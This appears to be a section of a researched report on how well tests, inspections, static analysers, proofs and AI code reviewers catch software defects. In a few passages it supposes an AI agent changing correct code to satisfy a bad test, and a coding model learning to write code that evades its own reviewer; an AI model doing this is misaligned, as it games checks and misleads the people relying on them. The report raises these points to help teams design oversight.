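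Wagner also cites rules of thumb from the consultant Capers Jones. Tests that programmers run on their own components rarely remove more than 25 percent of defects, and most other kinds of testing remove less than 30 percent when untrained staff do them. A well-planned series of tests by professional testers can remove more than 35 percent at each stage and 80 percent in total.

The two figures for professional testers are consistent if there are about four stages, since four stages that each remove 35 percent of the defects reaching them remove 82 percent in total. The stages' miss rates can be multiplied because each rate is measured on the defects that earlier stages left behind. For the same reason, 35 percent isn't what a later stage would catch if it came first.

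Jones's figures are weaker evidence than the experiments. Wagner reports them without saying how many projects they cover or how the companies counted defects. Industry figures usually have to treat the defects eventually found as the total, which overstates the catch rate. Companies that employ professional testers may also differ from others in ways that affect the result, whereas an experiment can assign people to methods at random.

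### The case that inspection was oversold

By the 1990s many companies followed a formal inspection procedure that Michael Fagan had described at IBM in 1976. Several reviewers read the work separately, met to pool and discuss what they had found, and gave the author a list of defects. Fagan later reported that inspections of two programs had found 82 and 93 percent of all the defects ever detected in them.

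Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, accepted that inspection finds defects but argued that studies overstated its savings and understated its costs. They identified four doubtful assumptions:

- Some studies assumed that every defect an inspection found would otherwise have reached customers, although testing would have caught some of them.
- Some assumed that inspection and testing find the same kinds of defect. In one industrial project, 60 percent of the issues that inspectors recorded had no effect on how the program ran, so no test would have found them.
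- Some assumed that each defect found early shortens testing by a fixed amount. In the authors' experience, testers ran the same tests whether or not anyone had inspected the code.
- Many relied on data from the 1970s, before fast computers made extensive testing cheap.

A Hewlett-Packard project shows how much the estimated saving from inspections depends on the assumptions. The project spent 90 hours on inspections, which found 12 critical and 78 lesser defects. Its analysts assumed that each critical defect would have taken 20 hours to find in system testing and that each lesser one would have required 6 hours of maintenance. On those assumptions, the inspections saved 12 × 20 + 78 × 6 − 90, or 618 hours. But earlier rounds of testing in the same project had found and fixed defects in about 6 hours each. Using 6 hours for the critical defects reduces the saving to 450 hours. If only the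 critical defects count, the inspections took 18 hours more than they saved, though this is a harsh comparison because part of the 90 hours went on the lesser defects.

Inspections also caused delays. A typical release of an AT&T telephone switch needed about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more participants. The researchers estimated that inspections lengthened one release's schedule from 60 weeks to 70.

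This weakens the claimed savings but mostly not the case for inspection as a second layer. If tests can't detect most of what inspectors report, inspection has a high marginal catch rate after testing, at least for a team that would refuse code because it is hard to maintain. It remains unclear how many of those issues justify refusing the code.

### Adding readers and teams

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested whether companies needed such large teams. For 18 months they followed a real project at Lucent Technologies to build a compiler with about 55,000 lines of new code. For each of 88 inspections, they randomly chose the team size (one, two or four reviewers) and the number of teams (one or two).

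Two reviewers found more defects per thousand lines than one, but four reviewers found no more than two did. Two separate teams of two also did no better than one team of two, and took about twice the effort. An earlier study of 106 inspections at IBM also found no difference between teams of three, four and five.

The Lucent result is surprising because in a typical inspection no two reviewers listed the same defect, so extra reviewers should have added to the total. Porter and colleagues point out that larger teams threw out more of the reported issues at their meetings, perhaps including some real defects. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a gain, since only 13 inspections had a team of four. It measured defects found per thousand lines rather than the share of defects caught, so differences in code quality add noise.

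Low overlap between reviewers' findings can also mean that the reviewers are missing a lot. If two independent reviewers each catch 10 percent of the defects, only 1 percent will be caught by both, so their lists will usually have nothing in common even though 81 percent of the defects remain.

Only 13 percent of the issues the reviewers wrote down while reading alone were defects that affected how the program worked. About half were false alarms, and most of the rest concerned style or ease of maintenance.

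In a larger experiment on repeated inspection, described in a 1995 review by Porter and colleagues, nine teams of three students each inspected the same requirements document, which contained 99 seeded defects. The average team found 35 percent, and the nine together found 78 percent, though no defect was found by all nine. If every defect had been equally hard to find and the teams had worked independently, together they would have missed only about 2 percent (0.65 to the ninth power). They actually missed 22 percent, or about 22 defects.

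The evidence for review meetings is mixed. Reviewers of design documents at AT&T found only about 5 percent of their defects at the meeting, compared with 30 percent in the Lucent code inspections. In a small experiment with 21 graduate students, those who spent extra time rereading on their own found more new defects than those who spent it in a meeting, which suggests that the extra time may matter more than the discussion.

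### Giving readers different tasks

If extra readers add little when they all do the same thing, it may help to give them different instructions. Porter and other colleagues tested this with 48 graduate students, who reviewed requirements documents in teams of three. Some teams used a checklist, some had no guidance, and in others each member followed a procedure for finding a different class of defect. The teams with different procedures found the most defects. Their members were better at finding the defects they were looking for and no worse at finding others. The checklist was no better than no guidance.

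Two later student experiments failed to confirm the advantage. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) mentions them but reports stronger evidence from industry. In its three-round study, 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom worked in pairs on modules from the company's own products. Each module was 375 to 915 lines long and contained 8 to 16 defects, most of them seeded.

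Every pair used two methods, a checklist and perspective-based reading, on different modules. With the checklist, both readers answered the same 27 questions, such as whether every variable had a value before the program used it. With perspective-based reading, one reader acted as a code analyst, working out what each function did and comparing it with the specification, much as Basili and Selby's code readers had. The other acted as a tester, inventing test cases and tracing them through the code by hand without running it.

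On average, pairs found 58 to 78 percent of the defects, depending on the method and the round. They found more with perspective-based reading in all three rounds, by about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, and spent less time per defect. The second round's result was inconclusive on its own, but the combined result was very unlikely to be due to chance.

The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from reading more carefully, because perspective-based reading changed both. It also didn't compare perspective-based reading with ordinary review, and scheduling determined who joined which training group. Still, it supports Porter and his colleagues' earlier conclusion at Lucent that better ways of looking for defects may matter more than the size and arrangement of teams.

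### What applies to AI-written work

All of these experiments used code written by people, but whoever writes the code, testing has to trigger a failure and then detect it. An automated test suite is better at detecting failures than Basili and Selby's testers were, because it compares each output with an expected result every time it runs. It can still miss a defect by never triggering the failure, so a coding agent that reports 97 percent coverage has given little evidence that its tests would expose a defect.

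The functional testers also hadn't written the program, and they worked from a specification that the researchers supplied. An agent's own tests may lack this advantage. An agent that misreads a request can write the same mistake into both the code and the tests, and the tests will then pass. The catch rates for functional testing therefore probably overstate how much an agent's own tests would catch.

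The catch rates for reading come from people who read slowly. Kamsties and Lott allowed three to four hours for each exercise, on programs of fewer than 300 lines. In the IBM study of 106 inspections, reviewers who covered fewer than 125 lines an hour found significantly more defects than those who went faster. At 125 lines an hour, one person needs eight hours to read a thousand lines, which an agent can write in minutes. A reviewer who skims the same change in half an hour is unlikely to find half of its defects.

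AI-written code may also contain a different mix of defects, which would change readers' overall catch rate even if they were equally good at finding each kind. At the rates in Basili and Selby's data, readers would catch 66 percent of the defects in a batch that was four-fifths wrong calculations and one-fifth interface defects, and 52 percent if the proportions were reversed. A team that wants to apply these rates should first sort a sample of its own agents' defects by kind.

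## What do automated rules catch that the other layers miss?

Static analysers catch small, well-defined mistakes more thoroughly than people do, and they find mostly different defects from tests. But they miss nearly all of the bugs that users later report. A machine-checked proof, another kind of rule-based check, can rule out a whole class of defects if its assumptions hold.

### How each check reaches a verdict

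The simplest method is pattern matching, which compares the code with a list of suspicious forms, such as calls to a C function that copies text without checking that it fits. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, note that pattern matching works even on code that doesn't compile. In the online shop's pull request, a pattern could match every database query that the program builds by joining pieces of text. It would also flag harmless queries, because the pattern ignores where the text came from.

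Data-flow analysis follows values through the program. The analyser works out the order in which statements can run and marks text from the web address as untrusted. It reports a defect if that text can reach the query without passing through a function that makes it safe. An analyser that allows for every conceivable path can prove a class of defects absent, but it raises false alarms about paths that never occur. Ignoring doubtful paths reduces false alarms but misses more defects. Rutar, Almazan and Foster (2004) point out in *A Comparison of Bug Finding Tools for Java* that no tool can give the right answer for every program, so each has to make this trade-off.

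A runtime sanitizer adds checks to a program during compilation. When the program runs, these checks report any forbidden operation, such as reading past the end of a list. A sanitizer can therefore expose a memory error even when the output happens to be right and the test passes. Like a test, though, it covers only the inputs that somebody runs.

A bounded model checker turns the program into a logical formula and searches for any input that would break a rule. Each pass through a loop makes the formula longer, so the checker follows loops for only a fixed number of passes. A machine-checked proof can cover any number of passes. Someone writes a proof that the program meets a specification, and a separate program, the proof checker, confirms every step.

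| Check | What a pass establishes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | The listed patterns don't occur | The tool read all the code |
| Data-flow analysis | The class of defect is absent, but only if the analyser allows for every path | The analyser models the language and libraries correctly |
| Tests | The results were right for the inputs tried | The expected results are right |
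| Runtime sanitizer | Those runs performed no operation that the sanitizer detects | None about other runs, which it doesn't cover |
| Bounded model checking | No input breaks the rules within the loop limit | The limit covers every real run, if the result is to hold for the whole program |
| Machine-checked proof | The program meets the specification for every input covered | The specification and the model of the computer are right |

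### What analysers add to tests and reviews

For *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2005), Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues ran three static analysers on five Java projects, four from the phone company O2 Germany and one by students. Experienced developers helped them check whether each warning pointed to a real defect.

Two-thirds of the warnings were false alarms, with rates of 31 percent for PMD, 47 percent for FindBugs and 96 percent for QJ Pro. More than half of the false alarms came from a single QJ Pro rule, which warns when a program ignores the result of a function. Only 4 of that rule's 693 warnings were real. FindBugs reported 4 real cases of the same defect with no false alarms. A team can therefore remove many false alarms by switching off a few rules.

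The tests and the tools found none of the same defects. Tests found problems such as missing checks on user input. Of the real defects the tools found, 86 percent only made the code harder to maintain, which no test would detect. The tools also found database connections that the program never closed. These could bring a system down under heavy load, but the researchers didn't test for that. Tests found defects in only two of the five projects, probably because the others were already mature, so there was little chance of an overlap.

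People reviewed only one project, of about 3,000 lines. Three developers, including the author, found every type of defect that the tools had found, and 17 more types. But the tools found seven variables that the program set and never used, while the reviewers listed only one. The reviewers found eight needless conditions and the tools only one, because recognising the others required following the program's logic. The tools therefore added no new types of defect to the review, but they did add at least six individual defects.

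The tools did worse on serious defects. Across all five projects, the three methods found 63 defects that could crash the program or give wrong results. The tools found 12 of them, the tests 25 and the review 26, even though the review covered only the one small project.

Nortel Networks, a maker of telephone equipment, added static analysis to its development process in 2001. In *A Study of Static Analysis for Fault Detection in Software*, Zheng, Williams and colleagues sorted the defects that each layer found in three large products totaling more than three million lines of C and C++.

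| Kind of defect | Static analysis | Inspection | System tests | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment (such as a variable with no starting value) | 72% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Checking (such as a missing check on a value) | 28% | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| Algorithm | 0% | 36% | 38% | 30% |
| Function (a feature that is missing or wrong) | 0% | 1% | 56% | 70% |
| Documentation | 0% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 0% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

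Static analysis found only two kinds of defect, which made up less than 5 percent of test failures and none of the customers' reports. They may be absent from customer reports because they rarely trouble customers, or because the tools had already removed them. The records for customer reports were also thin, and the researchers classified most reports with no known cause as "function".

At Nortel, specialists screened static analysis warnings before developers saw them, which reduced false alarms to about 1 percent but may have discarded some real defects. Even with the cost of screening included, static analysis cost 28 to 39 percent less per defect found than inspection.

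### How many reported bugs would an analyser have caught?

In two Nortel releases, static analysis found 31 and 37 percent of the defects known to be present when it ran. Catch rates are much lower when researchers start from bugs that users reported. In *An Evaluation of Two Bug Pattern Tools for Java*, Wagner, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2008) took a random sample of reports about a sales system of almost 600,000 lines and traced 72 of them to faults in the code. Neither FindBugs nor PMD had warned about any of the 72, though with a sample of that size the true catch rate could be as high as about 4 percent. Of the 72 faults, 39 were logic errors, such as omitting a case the program should handle.

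In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three widely used analysers on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects. Together the tools caught 27 of them, or 4.5 percent.

The two sets of figures differ mainly because they use different lists of defects. Nortel's list included everything the analysers had found, so they got credit for defects that customers might never have noticed. A list of reported bugs contains only what got past the checks developers were already using, so it is a better guide to what an analyser would add after those checks than to what it would catch if it ran first.

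A catch rate also depends on what counts as a catch. Thung, Lucia and colleagues (2014), in *To what extent could we detect field defects?*, ran five analysers on versions of three Java programs from before developers had fixed certain bugs. In 78 cases the fault was confined to one line. PMD flagged the faulty line in 77 of these, but its warning described the problem in only one. FindBugs flagged the line in 50 and described the problem in 6. Together, the five tools flagged about half or more of the lines in each program, so they were bound to hit many faulty lines by chance.

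Analysers do better on security defects in C, where mistakes in handling memory are common. Lipp and colleagues tested six analysers on 192 real vulnerabilities. The best one caught 53 percent if any warning in an affected function counted, but only 20 percent if it had to flag every affected function and name the right class of weakness. Many earlier studies reported catch rates of around 80 percent on seeded defects, which are usually small changes to a single instruction and therefore easier to spot than real defects. A team that tests its analyser only on seeded defects may overestimate how many real ones it will catch.

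Better rules could raise these rates. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) describes a study by Mehrpour and LaToza, who turned problems found in human code review into rules. They concluded that static analysis might detect up to three-quarters of all bugs. They wrote the rules after seeing the problems, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. But it suggests that a team can catch more bugs with an analyser by adding a rule whenever reviewers keep finding the same mistake.

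Warnings can also show reviewers where to look, even when they don't describe the fault. In the 2008 study, the developers had changed 28 classes (units of Java code) to fix the 72 faults. At least one tool had raised a warning in 27 of those classes, but in only 24 percent of all classes. Length may explain some of this difference, since longer classes have more room for both warnings and faults, and the researchers didn't adjust for it.

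### Running several analysers

Analysers often give different results even when they check for the same mistake. Rutar and colleagues ran four tools on five Java programs, and three of the tools checked whether a program might try to use an object that doesn't exist. ESC/Java gave 9,120 such warnings, JLint 449 and FindBugs 18. ESC/Java treats an object as possibly missing unless a programmer has added a note saying otherwise, and these programs had no such notes. FindBugs doesn't report many of the cases it can't settle. In another category, PMD missed three real errors that FindBugs caught, because other code interrupted the pattern PMD was checking for.

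Two tools that mostly raise false alarms will have little overlap, so low overlap doesn't mean that each tool finds many real defects the other misses. Rutar and colleagues had far too many warnings to check them all, so their results show how much the tools disagree but not how many more real defects a second tool would find.

Lipp and colleagues could measure the benefit because they knew where the vulnerabilities were. On the most generous count, the best combination of analysers found 34 more of the 192 vulnerabilities than the best single tool, which reduced the miss rate from 47 to 30 percent. It also flagged another 15 percent of the 55,203 functions in the programs, or roughly 240 for each extra vulnerability it found. Some of those functions may contain vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

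A more powerful method can find more defects with fewer false alarms, but it may not work on ordinary programs. Rutar and colleagues also tried Bandera, a model checker, on 16 small programs that came with it. Eight could deadlock, meaning that their parts could wait for each other forever. Bandera found all eight and raised no false alarms, while JLint found problems in five, and FindBugs and PMD found none. But Bandera couldn't analyse any of the five full-sized programs, because they all used Java's standard library.

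### Sanitizers and model checking on AI-written code

In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) measured how far different kinds of check agree on AI-written code. Their collection, VulBench-CPP, contains 8,918 C++ programs that solve 851 competitive-programming tasks. Three open-weight models wrote 7,223 of the programs, and people wrote the rest. The researchers checked the programs with tests, two static analysers, two sanitizers and the bounded model checker ESBMC.

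Sanitizers need a running program, so the comparison covers the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test. The sanitizers flagged 657 of these, ESBMC flagged 1,280, and both flagged 120. If the two methods had flagged programs independently, they would have shared about 170 (657 × 1,280 ÷ 4,962).

The sanitizers and ESBMC agree less often than chance predicts. This is surprising, because two checks that detect the same defects should agree more often, since both would pass the sound programs. Most of the shortfall comes from programs on which ESBMC reached no verdict. The sanitizers flagged 537 programs that ESBMC didn't, and in 438 of those cases ESBMC had run out of time, failed to read the code or stopped with an error. Among the 2,162 programs that ESBMC did decide, both checks would flag about 130 if they were independent, which is close to the actual 120.

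Even there, the two methods agreed no more often than chance predicts, partly because they consider different inputs. ESBMC allows any input, including ones the task rules out. For example, it flagged a program that would fail if the number of items in a list were about minus two billion. The sanitizers cover only the test inputs, but they follow each run to its end. In one program, they caught a counter that overflowed after more than two billion iterations of a loop. ESBMC missed the overflow because it followed each loop for only ten iterations.

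A flag isn't a confirmed defect. A sanitizer reports something that happened when the program ran, but a violation found by ESBMC matters only if the input that causes it can occur. The figures are also counts of programs, not defects, and two methods can flag the same program for different reasons. We therefore can't infer how many defects both methods found from the 120 programs they both flagged.

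The sanitizers flagged few programs in this collection that the tests had missed. Of the 657 programs they flagged, only 41 had passed all their tests, so rejecting every program that failed a test would already have stopped the other 616. But a failed test doesn't reveal a memory error, so a programmer who corrects the output may leave the error in place.

The choice of check also affects whether AI-written code looks worse than human code. The sanitizers flagged 9.3 percent of the models' compiled programs and 2.6 percent of the human ones. Of the programs it could decide, ESBMC flagged 57 percent of the models' and 60 percent of the human ones. These flag rates are a poor guide to the coding agents that companies use in late 2026, because the three models tested are much weaker. Only 19 percent of their tested programs passed every test, compared with 75 percent of the human programs,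 which had already been accepted as correct solutions.

VulBench-CPP shows why a pipeline should record a missing verdict separately from a pass. At first ESBMC couldn't read 57 percent of the programs, mostly because of one line that loads all of C++'s standard libraries at once. Replacing that line and making two other small edits cut the share to 26 percent. But ESBMC then ran out of time on many of the programs it could read, and it reached a verdict on only 40 percent of the collection. A pipeline that treated "no violation reported" as a pass would have let most programs through unchecked.

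### Tests that reject correct work

Coding benchmarks are a good place to look for false alarms from tests, because many models attempt the same tasks and researchers can examine why they fail. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model writes code for a real project from a description of the change, and tests the model hasn't seen check whether the code is right.

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of a coding benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. Both reviews covered only those 286 tasks, so neither could find a broken task that the filter had missed.

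Some of the tests were too strict because they required details of the solution that the description never mentioned. A test might call a function by a particular name and fail a correct program that uses another. Other descriptions left out required behaviour or misled models. According to OpenAI, tests taken from pull requests are often too strict because they were written to confirm one particular change. An earlier OpenAI audit of a similar benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, also found many tests that rejected correct solutions.

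Tests can also be too lenient. The engineers judged that in 9.4 percent of all tasks, the main problem was tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. In the agents' review, the figure was 4.1 percent. Even a thorough test suite covers only part of what a project requires, and maintainers reject some changes that pass every test.

Broken tests make a benchmark score hard to interpret. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of the top score must come from broken tasks, since at most 70 percent are sound. A model can pass a broken task because the tests are too lenient, or because the model guesses an unstated detail or remembers it from training.

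A company's own tests probably reject correct work less often than SWE-Bench Pro's do, because developers can fix a test as soon as it blocks good code. An agent may be less likely than a developer to question a test, and if told to make every test pass, it may change correct code to satisfy a bad one. A team can estimate how often this could happen by having someone examine a sample of the changes its tests reject.

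### Proof as the strongest rule

A machine-checked proof can cover inputs that no test has tried. Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a much cheaper way to produce proofs. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

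The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, in which a program is run on many generated inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. Fuzz testing can rule out crashes only for the inputs tried, while Claude's proofs cover every input up to a size limit.

Claude also found bugs in the libraries that had gone undetected for years, and had to fix some of them before it could complete a proof. Attempting a proof can therefore reveal defects that earlier checks missed, as well as confirm that code is sound.

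The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) cover the libraries' compiled code, which is what the computer runs, so the compiler can't introduce a mistake after the proof. Nobody has to read the 180 million lines, because a proof checker confirms each step, whether a person or a model wrote it. A team can therefore accept a proof from a model it wouldn't trust to review code, as long as the team trusts the proof checker and the statement being proved.

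EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover programs built from 239 entry points, with inputs under 64 megabytes. They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Under those conditions, the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A proof doesn't cover parts of the library that its entry point never uses, or real processor behaviour that the model leaves out.

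The proofs also don't show that the libraries give correct results. A library that reads images could turn every picture upside down without crashing. The online shop's original invoice page could have been proven never to crash and still have shown customers each other's invoices. A proof would catch that defect only if somebody had thought to include a requirement in the specification that every invoice shown belongs to the customer who asked for it.

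A specification can also be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose a team's specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

If an agent writes both the program and the specification, it can make the same mistake in both, just as it can when it writes its own tests. Suppose the agent takes "customer" to mean a company account, when the shop meant an individual. It could then prove that the invoice page shows customers only their own invoices, even though employees of the same company can read each other's. Somebody who knows what the shop wants should therefore read the specification, which can be much shorter than the code and the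 proof.

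## How much does a model critic catch, and how many false alarms does it raise?

A model critic can look for defects that nobody has written a rule for. In 2026 benchmarks, the best critics found between a third and four-fifths of the known defects, depending on the models tested and how the researchers compiled their lists of defects. On public projects, developers acted on about three in five of the comments these tools left.

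### How an AI reviewer works

Most AI reviewers start when somebody opens a pull request. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool gathers context and a language model searches it for problems. Some tools then remove likely false alarms and rank what remains before posting comments. The newest reviewers are agents, which choose what to read and can run the code.

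In the online shop's pull request, such a reviewer would start with the diff and then open the functions that the new invoice page calls. It might also read the page that lists a customer's orders and see that this page checks who owns each order. The invoice page has no such check, so the reviewer proposes a defect: one customer could read another's invoices. To test this, it can create two customers, log in as one and request the other's invoice. If the request fails because shared code checks ownership elsewhere, the reviewer drops the idea. If the request succeeds, the reviewer ranks the defect against its other findings and comments on the line that loads the invoice.

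The system described in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) uses several agents to search for bugs in parallel, verify what they find and rank the bugs by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* reported that some developers doubted the system would be practical for teams with many pull requests.

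Agents often skip the testing step. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, recorded what ten models did while reviewing pull requests in their benchmark, CRBugBench. The agents spent 75 percent of their turns reading and searching, and only 8 percent running code. The six strongest models opened the file with the known bug in 96 percent of reviews and commented on that file in 80 percent, but they described the bug correctly in only 56 percent.

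Wrong diagnoses are common in security reviews too. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built SecPRBench from 265 real changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability into software such as Firefox. In 68 percent of the misses, the agent commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl caused it to keep using memory after releasing it. All eight models commented on the right file, but four reported nearly the opposite mistake, that the program failed to release the memory.

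Running the code can expose a wrong diagnosis that reading it doesn't. In one CRBugBench task, every model believed a code comment and a pull request description that both stated what the code was supposed to do, although the code did something else. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 agents, including some told to attack the finding, endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL, which a single test refuted.

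Evidence is mixed on whether giving a critic more context helps. OpenAI's reviewer improved once it could search the repository and run code, but all eight models in Kumar's benchmark scored worse when he added material from outside the diff. Kumar's models received a fixed selection of text and couldn't look anything up, whereas an agent can fetch just the function it needs. That may explain only part of the difference, because his models were also older.

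### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI's formula for the worth of a comment also implies how sure a reviewer should be before it comments. The worth is positive only if

p > (V + F) ÷ (S + F),

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S the saving if it is, V the cost of checking it and F the extra cost of a false alarm.

Suppose an engineer takes 10 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes the equivalent of another 20 minutes in lost concentration and trust. How likely a comment must be to be correct before it is worth showing then depends on how much time it would save.

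| Possible defect | Saving if the comment is right | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can read each other's invoices | 600 minutes | 5% |
| A slow database query | 30 minutes | 60% |
| A typo in a code comment | 5 minutes | Never worth making |

A reviewer that is only 30 percent sure of the invoice defect should still mention it, because the comment is worth 0.3 × 600 − 10 − 0.7 × 20 = 156 minutes. A reviewer that comments only when it is at least 80 percent sure would leave it out. Using a single confidence threshold for every kind of defect therefore works badly for serious ones.

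Checking can take much longer than 10 minutes. In a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz described comments on her own code that she thought were wrong until an hour's work showed they were right. If V is 60 minutes, the comment about the slow query is never worth making, and the comment about the invoice defect is worth making only if it has at least a 13 percent chance of being right. A reviewer that has run the code can include the steps that trigger the failure, which makes the comment quicker to check and more likely to be right.

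The saving also depends on what the other layers would catch. If the shop's tests would report the slow query a few minutes later anyway, the critic's comment saves almost nothing.

The work of checking a report can fall on someone other than the person who sent it. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, curl closed its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, after AI-generated reports pushed the share its maintainers could confirm below 5 percent. At that rate, the maintainers had to reject more than 19 reports for each one they confirmed.

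### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

OpenAI's reviewer leaves comments on 36 percent of the pull requests that the company's coding agent, Codex, writes entirely by itself. Trębacz and colleagues report that 46 percent of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written pull requests.

None of these figures is a catch rate, because they don't include the number of defects present. Suppose Codex writes 1,000 pull requests, the reviewer leaves one comment on each of 360, and authors respond to 46 percent of the comments by fixing a real defect. The reviewer has caught about 166 defects. Its catch rate is 83 percent if the pull requests contained 200 defects, but 17 percent if they contained 1,000.

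The gap between 46 and 53 percent may exist because the reviewer is wrong more often about Codex's code, or because people take less trouble over code they didn't write. Developers also ignore some correct comments and put off acting on others.

Another of OpenAI's tests comes closer to measuring a catch rate. The team took defects that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then measured what share of them a newer reviewer caught with different amounts of computation. The newer reviewer caught a larger share in human-written code than in Codex's code, and cutting its computation hurt its performance more on Codex's code. These catch rates are probably too high, because the defects all came from one AI reviewer, so the test leaves out those that AI reviewers tend to miss.

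Codex writes and reviews code with the same underlying model, so it might learn to write code that gets past its own review. Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer raises useful issues on Codex-written and human-written code. So far, they consider it similarly effective on both.

After Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. That share doesn't measure how many defects the reviewer catches, because a tool could leave a substantive comment on every pull request and still miss many defects.

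Anthropic also says that its engineers marked less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. That doesn't mean they confirmed the other 99 percent, because engineers may ignore a false alarm without marking it. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 findings and engineers mark 9 as incorrect. If they mark every false alarm, precision is 99.1 percent. If they mark only one in 20, there are 180 false alarms and precision is 82 percent. To confirm a finding, somebody has to reproduce the failure or establish that the code is wrong.

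Outside experts rated AI reviewers' comments on public projects less favorably. In *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), experts assessed 150 comments from 11 AI reviewers and judged that 61 percent identified a real issue. The figure for Claude was also 61 percent, though from only 18 comments. The gap between these results and Anthropic's could arise partly because the projects were different, the comments may have come from another Claude product, and outsiders know less about a code base than its own engineers do. Unmarked false alarms could also account for part of the gap.

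Anthropic's tool finds an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 0.5 in those with fewer than 50. It therefore finds fewer issues per line in the large ones, with less than 0.75 per 100 lines compared with more than 1 in the small ones. Large changes may contain fewer defects per line, or the tool may miss a larger share of them. The second explanation fits the results in CodeReviewBench, where AI reviewers' catch rates fell sharply as pull requests grew.

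### How the list of defects changes the score

Benchmarks give different results for AI reviewers partly because they define a defect differently. Some use human review comments. Others start from a bug that was fixed later and trace it back to the pull request that introduced it. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used the tracing method on 174 pull requests from Python projects. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues used two lists of defects, one from experts and one from what authors fixed after a review.

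| Benchmark | Source of the list | Catch rate | Precision, or the nearest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewBench, public pull requests | What authors fixed after the review | 42% on average | Authors acted on 60% of comments |
| CodeReviewBench, 50 pull requests | Experts | 47% for the median tool | 45% for the median tool |
| Kumar | Human comments | 15–31% | 19–42% of comments made false claims |
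| Code Review Agent Benchmark | Human comments, converted into tests | 20–32% | 84% of 92 sampled comments were useful |
| CRBugBench | Human comments about bugs | 80% for the best model | Not measured |
| CRBugBench | Later fixes | 64% for the best model | Not measured |
| CR-Bench-v2 | Later fixes | Up to 34% | 78% of one tool's comments were useful |
| SecPRBench | Later security fixes | 33–78% | Not measured |

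Lists made from human comments usually make critics look worse. People comment on design and maintainability as well as bugs, and a critic loses points if it doesn't raise the same concerns. A correct comment about something people missed can also count as a false alarm, though Kumar avoids this by counting such comments as plausible rather than false.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues turned each human comment into a test, gave the AI reviewer's comments to a coding agent and checked whether the agent's revised code passed. This is a high standard because the AI reviewer has to notice the problem and also prompt the right fix. In one pull request, a human reviewer and Claude Code both objected to a 200-character limit on a piece of text. Claude Code suggested a higher limit, but the human wanted no limit, so Claude Code failed the test. Four-fifths of the tests check what the code looks like rather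 than what it does, and the AI reviewers generally did worse on those tests.

For CRBugBench, Yang, He and colleagues kept only the human comments that described bugs, about a tenth of those they sampled. The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 80 percent of these bugs in its five highest-ranked comments. The bugs better match what critics look for, but the models are also newer. On the whole benchmark, the top score rose from 48 to 72 percent between February and July 2026.

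In CRBugBench, all ten models caught a smaller share of the bugs that people fixed after the code was merged than of the bugs that human reviewers caught before merging. Claude Opus 5's catch rate fell from 80 to 64 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 70 to 47 percent. The bugs fixed later had already got past human review, so the lower rate better indicates what share of the remaining bugs a critic would catch after that review, though it leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

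Tracing can also make a test easier. Pereira and colleagues used a language model to discard defects that a reviewer couldn't infer from the code. This makes the test fairer, but it leaves out a kind of defect that critics miss in practice. Public bugs and their fixes may also appear in a model's training data. When Yang, He and colleagues tested models on two private repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5 percent. About a fifth of the drop occurred because fewer of the private bugs were visible from the diff alone.

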